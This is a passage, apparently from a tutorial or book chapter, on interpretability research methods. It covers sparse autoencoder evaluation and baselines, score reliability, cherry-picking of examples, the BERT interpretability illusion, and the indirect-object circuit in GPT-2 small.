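| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| The SAEs learned little | They miss features that are known to exist, and offer little advantage over simpler methods in practice |
| The scores are insensitive | SAEs known to differ in quality get similar scores, while some other measure separates them |
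| The baseline inherits real structure | Its features reflect that structure, and its score collapses when the structure is removed |

There is strong evidence that the features sparse autoencoders find in random networks inherit their structure from the input, since they mostly track single tokens, which are already distinct there. When Heap and colleagues gave tokens inconsistent embeddings, the auto-interpretability scores fell to about chance, even though the network's weights were fully trained.

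A short calculation shows how random weights can preserve structure. Suppose an input is a combination of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where most of the numbers in $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few numbers in $z$ still describe the input, so an SAE can still look for them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network made pure noise look sparser, so some of the apparent structure may come from the architecture. They leave open whether the architecture or the structure already in the input matters more.

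The frozen baselines start with far more information, since their input comes from a trained language model and contains whatever that model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues explain the sparse probing scores by the size of the dictionary: among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept such as sentiment by chance. Their baselines test whether training the SAE produces better features than partly random ones, but can't test whether the features reflect something the language model learned, because that information is in the input to both the trained SAE and the baselines.

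Defenders of SAEs have mostly disputed what the results mean. According to a comment in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who helped create SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, accepted the random-network result but thought that the auto-interpretability pipeline partly explained it. The commenter also found it unsurprising that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. The critics hold a similar position. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues describe theirs as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs.

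Heap and colleagues found direct evidence that some of the scores are insensitive to SAE quality. They trained deliberately poor SAEs on the billion-parameter model, with dictionaries 2 times the size of the activation instead of 64 times, and 4 active features instead of 32. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the auto-interpretability scores were similar.

One of Korznikov and colleagues' runs on another model, Llama-3-8B, is an accidental example. An SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on sparse probing, the same as guessing, so it was plainly broken. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This is probably because an edit that changes nothing never changes the target fact but preserves all the others, so its average score is about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51. This layer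 and the Llama one supply 20 of the paper's 30 significance tests on causal editing, and a good SAE has little room to stand out at either. Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, since the trained SAE scored 0.72 there.

The artificial data shows that SAEs can learn little, with some designs missing nearly everything. Practical tests are also discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAE-based probes under difficult conditions such as scarce data and noisy labels. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), they did worse than ordinary logistic regression. The evidence on steering, which means altering activations to change a model's behaviour, is contested. AxBench, a comparison of steering methods, found that simple baselines outperform SAEs, but *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply whose title claims that SAEs "can outperform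 simple baselines".

The trained SAEs still beat the frozen versions significantly on reconstruction in all 30 comparisons across layers and models, on sparse probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. Most plausibly, SAEs learn real structure, but the usual scores exaggerate how much of their success comes from learning it.

### Reliability of the scores

Small gaps between scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much a score varies by chance. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single-run scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For sparse probing with one feature, $s$ was 0.009, so the difference must be at least 0.035. The corresponding figure for auto-interpretability was 0.016.

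The 0.03 gap on sparse probing is below Chanin's threshold for that metric, while the 0.03 gap on auto-interpretability exceeds its threshold. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from a different SAE and exclude the variation from training a new one. That variation can be large. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the trained SAE's causal editing scores at layer 12 had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between training runs. For sparse probing, based on three runs per version, the 95% interval for the trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder is roughly −0.02 to 0.08. The data are therefore consistent with no lead or with one nearly three times the reported gap.

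A score can also be repeatable but wrong. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, and added a perfect SAE built from those features. Sparse probing ranked the SAEs fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn. But with 16 features per probe, it saturated on the simplest tasks, where nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy even though their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

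Two other SAEBench measures did much worse. Spurious correlation removal, which measures how well deleting features removes a bias from a probe, ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting features damages one probe without damaging related ones. When enough features were deleted, its scores on real activations fell as training went on. Chanin recommends against using either measure. This method can't validate auto-interpretability or causal editing, because both need real language.

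Auto-interpretability has another weakness. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed the texts used for evaluation, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. These choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE, which contributed at most 11%. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation:

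$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the conditions change. Rewording a feature's description should hardly change its score, yet fuzzing had an ICC of only 0.24 on one model and 0.27 on the other. Detection, in which a model judges whole passages instead of marked tokens, had ICCs of 0.82 and 0.93.

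Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing in their random-network study, but this doesn't overturn their result. They compared averages over 100 features, which van der Ben and colleagues found much more stable than the scores of individual features, and detection also gave similar results for trained and random networks. The problem is worse for anyone who uses the scores to select features. With detection and two other scoring methods, the ten best features from two random draws of examples overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less.

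Better reconstruction can accompany less reliable features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features stayed active in TopK SAEs. Raising the number of features allowed per token from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error in their widest SAEs from 1.35 to 0.89. Across all widths, however, the chance that a rare feature stayed active after paraphrasing fell from 0.65 to 0.50. Some features may legitimately depend on exact wording, but a researcher who measured only reconstruction would miss this drop.

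### Method, metric or check

When a method fails to beat its baseline, the fault may lie in the method, the metric or the check. It is best to blame the method last:

1. Examine the check. If the baseline still contains the structure that the claim is about, or the results are too noisy to reveal a gap that would matter, the check has failed. It needs a different baseline or more runs before it can count against the method.
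2. Test the metric on known cases, including one built to be right and one built to be wrong. If it can't rank them correctly, the metric has failed for this purpose.
3. If the check and the metric both hold up, the method has failed, but only for the claim and setting that the check covered.

BatchTopK's result on the constant artificial data shows a failure of the method, because the true features were known, the score compared them directly with what the SAE had learned, and TopK's result showed that they could be found. Spurious correlation removal failed as a metric because it penalized a perfect SAE. The sparse probing comparison at layer 12 failed as a check of whether training improves that score, because three runs are too few to tell.

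Whether a random network's similar auto-interpretability score counts against a paper depends on what the paper claims. If the paper cites a high average score as proof that a network learned abstract concepts, a random network is a suitable baseline, and its similar score shows that the metric is inadequate for that claim. If the paper claims only that the SAE found patterns a language model can describe, the random network's score is no objection, since single tokens are patterns too.

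Passing a reconstruction check is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The trained SAEs beat every frozen baseline on reconstruction, so training clearly improves the fit. But on the artificial data, SAEs with a reasonable fit missed almost every feature. Korznikov and colleagues therefore advise judging the gap between an SAE and the baselines separately on each measure, instead of giving the SAE a single pass or fail.

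## Choosing examples and reporting how they were chosen

Scores average over many features, so most papers also print a few individual examples. Their value as evidence depends on how the authors chose them. Suppose one author examines forty features and prints the neatest, while another prints the first feature drawn at random. The two figures could be identical, but the second is much better evidence of what the method usually finds.

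### Cherry-picking without bad faith

A researcher can choose a misleading example without intending to. For instance, someone testing whether a model tracks quotations might try four prompts at each of five layers and score every run with two metrics. Most of the 40 results are muddled and one is clear. The researcher reports the clear one because it is the easiest to explain, and leaves out the other 39 because by then they seem like practice.

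If a convincing but false story appears 5% of the time, the chance of at least one in 40 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

As with tests on several layers, attempts on the same model overlap, so the true figure is probably lower.

A success is much weaker evidence when the researcher reports only the best of many attempts. The risky prediction described earlier had a 5% chance of coming true if the claim was wrong, and a single success raised belief in the claim from 50% to 94%. If the researcher makes 40 attempts, at least one success is almost certain if the claim is right, but there is also an 87% chance of one if the claim is wrong. Reporting the best attempt should then raise belief from 50% to only 53%.

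Readers can correct for this if they know the *denominator*, the number of examples the researcher tried. A wrong claim would succeed on two of 40 attempts on average, so two successes would not support the claim. If the attempts are independent, the probability of getting 12 successes by luck is below one in a million. An author with 12 successes therefore has a good reason to report the 28 failures, because readers need the total to see how strong the evidence is.

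Researchers can also cherry-pick while interpreting a single result. Someone who expects to find a quotation feature may count an ambiguous page as a success and dismiss one that doesn't fit as a bad example. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of interpretability methods, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) warn that cherry-picking and confirmation bias help make models seem more interpretable than they are. They also note that results in the field depend on human interpretation.

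Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, formally define cherry-picking for counterfactual explanations. If a model refuses someone a loan, for example, a counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to approve it. There are usually many valid explanations. Given a fixed set of them and a fixed rule for ranking them, they count any explanation other than the top-ranked one as cherry-picked.

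In their example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have approved a man who earned €28,000, or a woman of 31 who had a permanent job and earned €26,000. If the lender's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, it reports the first, which has two changes rather than three. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender can look at both explanations and then announce a different rule, such as the smallest distance between the real applicant and the imagined one. After rescaling, the distances are 1.044 and 1.025, so the lender reports the second explanation. The switch is hard to spot because distance is a respectable rule.

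Hinns and colleagues found that an outside auditor's ability to detect cherry-picked explanations was extremely limited, even with full access to the explanation procedure. Legitimate explanations varied so much that cherry-picking had no discernible effect on the usual quality measures. They recommend constraining the procedure beforehand instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

Their experiments don't involve features or circuits, but an interpretability paper usually gives an auditor even less information, because it states no ranking rule. A rule such as "the figure will show the first four features drawn" is easy to write down before looking at the features, and it prevents the author from choosing which ones to show.

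### Which case for which claim

Drawing examples at random is not always the right choice. Social scientists deliberately choose typical cases, random cases or outliers, because each kind supports different inferences. The preface to *The Case for Case Studies* (Widner, Woolcock and Ortega Nieto), a collection on case studies in international development, raises the question of which kind a given case is and how anyone knows.

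| Case | Example for the quotation feature | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any quotation in the test texts, drawn by lottery | With enough draws, an estimate of how often the feature works |
| Typical | A quotation of average length in a news report | An account of how the feature usually works |
| Easy | A short line of dialogue between clear marks | Strong evidence against the claim if the feature fails, little support if it succeeds |
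| Hard | A long passage quoted from a statute | Strong support if the feature succeeds, little evidence against the claim if it fails |
| Deviant | A quotation on which the feature is inactive | A new idea about what the feature responds to |

If the feature is inactive on the plainest dialogue, the easy case, it is unlikely to track quotations anywhere. Success on the statute, the hard case, is impressive because the hypothesis held where the researcher expected it to fail, which is the reasoning Levy found implicit in political scientists' practice. The researcher has to call the case hard before seeing the result, since almost any success can look difficult in hindsight.

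To call a case typical, an author also has to measure enough quotations to know what is average and show where the chosen one falls. Without those measurements, an example described as typical is often just one the author liked.

A deviant case is useful because it doesn't fit the current explanation and can suggest a new one. Suppose a feature seems to activate on quotations but is inactive on one that uses single quotation marks. The researcher might then hypothesize that the feature responds only to double quotation marks, and would need to test this on other texts, since testing it on the quotation that suggested it would be circular.

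In a chapter of the same book, Tommaso Pavone discusses how to choose further cases. Researchers can use a case very similar to the first to test whether the finding generalises, and a very different one to explore the conditions under which it holds. For the quotation feature, these might be another novel and a page of computer code.

Widner and colleagues mention a common complaint about case studies, "selecting on the dependent variable," which means choosing cases because they show the outcome of interest. Interpretability researchers do this whenever they collect only the texts on which a feature is most active. Such texts can show whether a quotation feature is *specific*, meaning that a quotation is usually present when the feature is active, but not whether it is *sensitive*, meaning that the feature is usually active when a quotation is present. The collection leaves out every quotation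 the feature missed. To measure sensitivity, the researcher has to start from quotations and record how often the feature is active.

One case is enough to settle some claims. A single quotation on which the feature is inactive refutes the claim that it is active on all quotations. A single well-tested feature proves that such features exist, no matter how many others the author rejected.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's first large study of SAEs, is unusually clear about how its examples were chosen. It examines a few features of a one-layer language model in detail, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences, and calls them cherry-picked. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues chose features that are easy to check by computer. A program can easily tell whether text is in Arabic script, for example, but not whether it is about fantasy games. The paper offers these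 features as an "existence proof" and uses other evidence to argue that the typical feature is interpretable, so readers who doubt that broader claim can still accept the existence proof.

### The BERT illusion

For years, the standard way to name a neuron was to read the texts that activated it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can be badly misleading. They studied BERT's final layer, starting with neuron 221. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash, so it looked like a neuron for song titles.

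They then gave the same model 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, and the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each set of top sentences had an obvious theme, and a researcher who had used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the theme they saw.

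To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and took the ten sentences in one of four datasets that most activated each neuron. As controls, they did the same for random directions and also included sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators read each set without knowing whether its sentences were random or top-activating.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
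|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The results for random sentences show that the annotators weren't simply imagining patterns everywhere. But the top sentences for random directions had a clear theme as often as those for neurons, so the patterns had little to do with neurons. The themes also rarely carried over from one dataset to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

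Much of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster, so they resemble one another whether or not the direction represents anything. Another dataset occupies a different region of activation space, so a different cluster lies furthest along the same direction. A simple classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy from the activations alone.

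Some of the patterns also came from the annotators. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, a difference too large to attribute to the sentences alone.

Some of BERT's directions may still be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of the neuron–word pairs they checked, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. Almost none would by chance, so some of these relationships are real, but most trends found in one dataset did not hold across all four.

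The problem persists in newer research, although BERT is now an old model and the study used one activation for a whole sentence, while SAE research usually looks at individual tokens. In 2026, van der Ben and colleagues scored features from newer SAEs on four collections of text and found that a feature's score on one collection poorly predicted its score on another. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, where 1 would mean perfectly stable scores.

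Some of that instability may be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms ought to score higher on code than on Wikipedia. But two of the collections were general web text. When the scoring model predicted activations from a feature's description, the ten best features on one of these collections overlapped with the ten best on the other no more than expected by chance.

### Showing more than the best examples

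The most direct remedy is to use several datasets, which was the main advice of the BERT study. A false interpretation is less likely to hold across datasets that differ in subject and style, so a dataset each of news, fiction and code would be a stronger test than three datasets of news articles.

Another remedy is to show examples from a feature's whole activation range. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues sorted tokens by how strongly they activated it. Above an activation of 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script. Among tokens that barely activated it, only 25% were. A figure with only the strongest examples would have made the feature look almost perfectly specific to Arabic script.

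The figure across all levels was 81%, in a dataset where only 0.13% of tokens are Arabic, so the feature is highly selective but less pure than its top examples suggest. Bricken and colleagues argue that the weak activations matter less because stronger ones have larger effects on the output. This follows fairly directly from the mathematics of a one-layer model, but they acknowledge that the argument is less secure for larger models.

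They also looked for failures. In a random sample of texts, the Arabic feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix for "the". A second feature was active in exactly those places, and further features handled other parts of the script, so removing the first feature would not remove all the Arabic. An author who replaced those texts with tidier ones would have missed this.

For its claim about the typical feature, the study switched from chosen cases to a random sample. A person rated the sample by hand without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. The study also put every feature in the dictionary online with its examples, which is a good safeguard in itself because sceptical readers can look at features the authors didn't choose.

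Even a random sample depends on the pool it was drawn from. Van der Ben and colleagues aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. They drew 300 candidates for Pythia-160M, a small model, and 2,000 for Apertus-8B, because fewer of its features were active on the test texts. Requiring exactly ten activating examples for each feature would have cut the number of usable Apertus features by a further 51%.

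Each of these steps changes what a percentage means. Suppose a paper reports that 80% of features have accurate descriptions, but only one candidate in eight was active often enough to test. The 80% figure then applies only to that eighth. The rarer features may be just as interpretable or much less so, and we can't tell which from the 80% figure.

The denominator can also depend on which texts are used. In the Pythia experiment, 258 features had at least one activating example in the Pile, a mixed collection of text, but only 215 did in Wikipedia. An author who reports results on both datasets should say whether the results cover the same features.

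van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for papers that use auto-interpretability scores. Such a paper should report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
- how many activating examples it used per feature, and how it selected them
- how many independent random draws it made
- which model wrote the descriptions, including the version
- at least one measure of stability

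For the last item, they suggest repeating the evaluation with new random draws. The evaluation passes if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features from different draws overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts. Two lists of ten from 250 features share only 0.4 features on average by chance, so with short lists a pass can depend on a single shared feature. Lists of 50 would give a steadier result because they share ten features on average by chance.

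Most of the reporting fits in a caption, as in this invented example: "The dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 9,400 were active on at least ten texts. We drew 60 of these at random, and two raters agreed on a description for 41. The figure shows the first four drawn." If one of the four is hard to interpret, it stays in the figure. Researchers who study prompts instead of features can also report how often their method worked, as Anthropic did when it stated the share of prompts on which its attribution graphs gave satisfying results.

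### What a run of successes supports

Small random samples often succeed every time, and it is tempting to conclude that the method nearly always works. Suppose the true success rate is $p$. The chance that $n$ independent random cases all succeed is $p^n$. If $p$ is so low that this chance is under 5%, a perfect run would be surprising, so we can rule out such values with 95% confidence. The lowest rate that remains is the one for which $p^n = 0.05$:

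$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 successes out of 20, this gives $0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$, so the true rate is above 86% with 95% confidence.

| Random cases, all successful | True rate is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |

Papers often show three examples, but a method that fails more often than it works could still succeed on three random ones. To claim that a method works "most" of the time, an author needs at least five random examples, all of them successes. For samples of 20 or more with no failures, $1 - 3/n$ is a good approximation of the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate.

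Bricken and colleagues show ten random texts on which their DNA feature's activation was above 6, and all ten were DNA sequences. If the texts are independent samples, this gives a lower bound of 74% on the share of texts in that range that are DNA. The bound doesn't cover weaker activations, where their automatic test often classified the text as not DNA.

One failure in 20 examples lowers the bound from 86% to 78%, so replacing one bad example without saying so exaggerates the result more than it might seem.

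The formula is invalid if the author selected the cases for being successes. A method that works half the time will produce about 20 successes in 40 attempts. If a paper prints only those 20, a reader who applies the formula will conclude that the method works at least 86% of the time. The cases also have to be independent. Twenty tokens from one Arabic newspaper article are closer to one case than to twenty, because if the first token is Arabic, the rest almost certainly are too.

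### Findings that survive cherry-picking

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who both worked on the 2023 SAE study, think demands for numbers can do harm in a young field. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, they argue that looking closely at examples should count as first-class evidence in interpretability, and that some findings are so striking that cherry-picking doesn't matter.

Part of their argument is that summary statistics can hide important differences in data. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, but look completely different when plotted. Researchers in a mature field know which numbers they can trust and what those numbers miss. Interpretability researchers don't, so a paper can define a metric, measure it carefully with error bars, and still be wrong because the metric doesn't track the property the paper is about.

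This happened to their own team when they were testing tanh regularisation, a change to the penalty used in SAE training. The summary statistics looked very promising, and the team only realised that these were misleading when they later inspected the features.

Olah and Jermyn also think that numbers are most useful for choosing between known hypotheses. A physicist can design a measurement for which two theories of gravity predict different results. But a physicist in the 1800s who wanted to explain how the Sun produces energy couldn't have tested the right answer, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. They believe that interpretability is at a similar stage. A single number contains too little information to suggest a hypothesis that nobody has considered, but a detailed picture might suggest one.

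One proposed way to tell whether a picture shows something real is to look for the *signal of structure*, a pattern so complex and detailed that it can't be noise, a measurement artefact or a product of some other source. On this view, the pattern must come from the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. The proposal's main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. Hooke might have looked at hundreds of dull things first and not reported them, but the cells would still be real. Another of its examples is the weights between curve detectors in an image network, which form a pattern far too intricate for chance.

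The part about chance is sound when the pattern is improbable enough for the number of looks. If a pattern has probability $q$ of appearing by chance in one look, the probability that it appears somewhere in $N$ looks is at most $N \times q$. With $q$ at 5%, forty looks are enough to make a false success likely. With $q$ at one in a billion, a million looks leave a probability of at most 0.1%. Cherry-picking is therefore harmless when $q$ is much smaller than $1/N$.

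Nobody can calculate $q$ for a drawing of cells, because the pattern wasn't specified in advance. Olah and Jermyn therefore ask for structure orders of magnitude beyond what chance could produce. A feature that seems to activate more on dialogue on six pages out of ten falls far short of that standard.

Ruling out other sources is harder. Olah and Jermyn make an exception for saliency maps, which can look highly structured because the underlying photograph is structured. They say that when a result depends on both a network and an input, researchers have to consider each as a possible source before crediting the network.

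The BERT illusion shows how easily this condition fails. Chance does not explain why ten of neuron 221's top sentences were about the meaning of songs, or why annotators saw patterns nearly six times as often in neurons' top sentences as in random ones. The patterns came from the dataset and from the way BERT clusters similar sentences, so researchers could learn almost nothing about neuron 221 from them. The song-title reading failed only when the researchers ran the same experiment on other datasets. SAE features from random networks pose the same problem, since many have neat descriptions that reflect the input text.

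The weights between curve detectors support the argument better, because plotting them requires no input photograph or text that could supply the pattern. Results that involve an input still need a comparison with a random network or a random direction.

Examples corrected a misleading impression from the numbers in the tanh episode, but the examples themselves were misleading in the BERT illusion. Olah and Jermyn would probably not object, since they accept that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work and say that qualitative and quantitative approaches often strengthen each other.

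A cherry-picked example can show that something exists, but not how common it is. Hooke's drawing proved that there were cells in the piece of cork he looked at, but he would have needed many more samples to find out how widespread they are. Similarly, one spectacular feature can prove that an SAE is able to find such features, but readers need a random sample to judge whether another feature is likely to be any good.

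## How to build a case study

A random sample can show how often a method works, but it can't explain how a network produces a particular behaviour. That takes a case study. For the quotation feature, the steps would be:

1. Bound the case. Name the model, the behaviour and the texts, such as "closing double quotation marks in English news reports", and choose a measure of success.
2. State the hypothesis and its rivals. For each rival, find at least one result that it and the hypothesis predict differently.
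3. Gather evidence from methods that could fail in different ways. Ten patching experiments share any flaw in patching, but reading the network's weights doesn't.
4. Intervene on the proposed mechanism, and on something else of similar size for comparison.
5. Predict behaviour on new texts, and write the prediction down before running them.
6. Report what stays unexplained, including the texts on which the explanation fails.

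The best-known attempt to do most of this is from 2022, and later researchers have tested it unusually hard.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

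The case is narrow. Its texts come from fifteen sentence templates, filled with names, places and objects from short lists, and the answer is always a single token. Researchers still use the task for these reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because success is easy to score and the results can be compared with existing work on the mechanism.

The measure of success is the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher score in 99.3% of them.

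Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. They traced this procedure to *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head "attends" to a token to the extent that it takes information from that token. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and the proposed circuit contains 26 of them.

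| Type of head | Number | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next one |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same information by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry a signal to the end of the sentence that steers the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
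| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

### Tracing the circuit with path patching

Ordinary activation patching can't show whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads, because everything after the patch responds to it. Wang and colleagues therefore devised *path patching*, which isolates one route from a sending head to a receiver, either the model's output or one of the inputs to another head.

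1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the three-name version. Hold all other heads at their original values, and record what now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.
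4. Measure how far the logit difference falls, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

They started at the output and worked backwards. Patching three heads in the later layers greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching two others greatly increased it. The first three heads attended mostly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy names.

Wang and colleagues also used the heads' weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. For the three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good support for the label "name mover", because the calculation doesn't depend on patching or on where the heads attend in the IOI sentences.

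Next, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads might carry information about the repeated name's identity ("avoid the name John") or its position ("avoid the name in second position"). To find out which, they patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which the repeated name's position, its identity or both differed from the original.

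Both messages turned out to matter. The results roughly fit

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The identity signal $t$ works the same way, and is 0 if the name is random. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The formula summarises six measurements and isn't a prediction of new ones, but the experiment did separate two explanations that ordinary IOI sentences can't.

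The duplicate-token and induction heads come one step earlier. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the sentences differed only in which name was repeated, the figure was below 8%. So these heads seem to supply the position signal and not the name.

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying. A researcher who had run only this ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

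### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole using *mean ablation*, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences that have three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit.

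*Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ should be small}$$

The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for the task and either one is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. *Completeness* exposes the omission by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

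$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small}$$

where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without those heads. In the example, let $K$ be the whole of the circuit the researcher found. The circuit then has nothing left and fails, while the model still succeeds through the other one.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then searched for the worst case by building $K$ one head at a time, at each step drawing a random sample of heads and adding the one that increased the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (which matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence). The circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test. The sets that exposed the failure mixed heads from several classes, which made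 it hard to tell what the circuit was missing.

*Minimality* asks whether each head belongs in the circuit. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

The set $K$ is needed because backups can hide a head's contribution. For example, the circuit scored 0.24 without any of the S-inhibition heads and 1.01 with one of them restored, a gain equal to about 22% of the model's logit difference. Restoring each head added at least 1%, but some barely did. Two of the backup heads moved the score only from 0.41 to 0.45.

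The baseline was a simpler circuit with 13 of the full circuit's 26 heads and no backup or negative name movers. It was about as faithful as the full circuit. Tests on random sets and whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, but the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The full circuit's 87% faithfulness score is therefore no evidence for including the other 13 heads, and the case for them rests on completeness and minimality.

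### A prediction and the remaining gaps

If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

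This is a successful prediction with a sensible control, but it tests the procedure more than the circuit. Anyone who guessed that the model avoids repeated names would predict the same result without knowing about any of the heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these examples without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", a behavior their analysis doesn't cover.

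They also report that they mainly studied attention heads and left open the role of the *MLP layers*, which process each token's activations separately. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit needs these layers too.

*Case Study*, an online audit of the IOI claim, adds that nobody has systematically tested whether ablating the circuit also damages unrelated tasks. It also notes that researchers later found different sets of heads with comparable faithfulness, so the 26 heads may be one of several descriptions that fit. But the audit wrongly treats 87% as the loss from ablating the circuit, when it is what remained after Wang and colleagues ablated everything else. The distinction matters because a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, as the backup heads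 show on a smaller scale.

### What the 87% depends on

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit's faithfulness in other reasonable ways. They expressed the score as the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Depending on the method, the score could exceed 100%, meaning the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, or fall below 0%, meaning it favours "John".

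Several choices affected the score:

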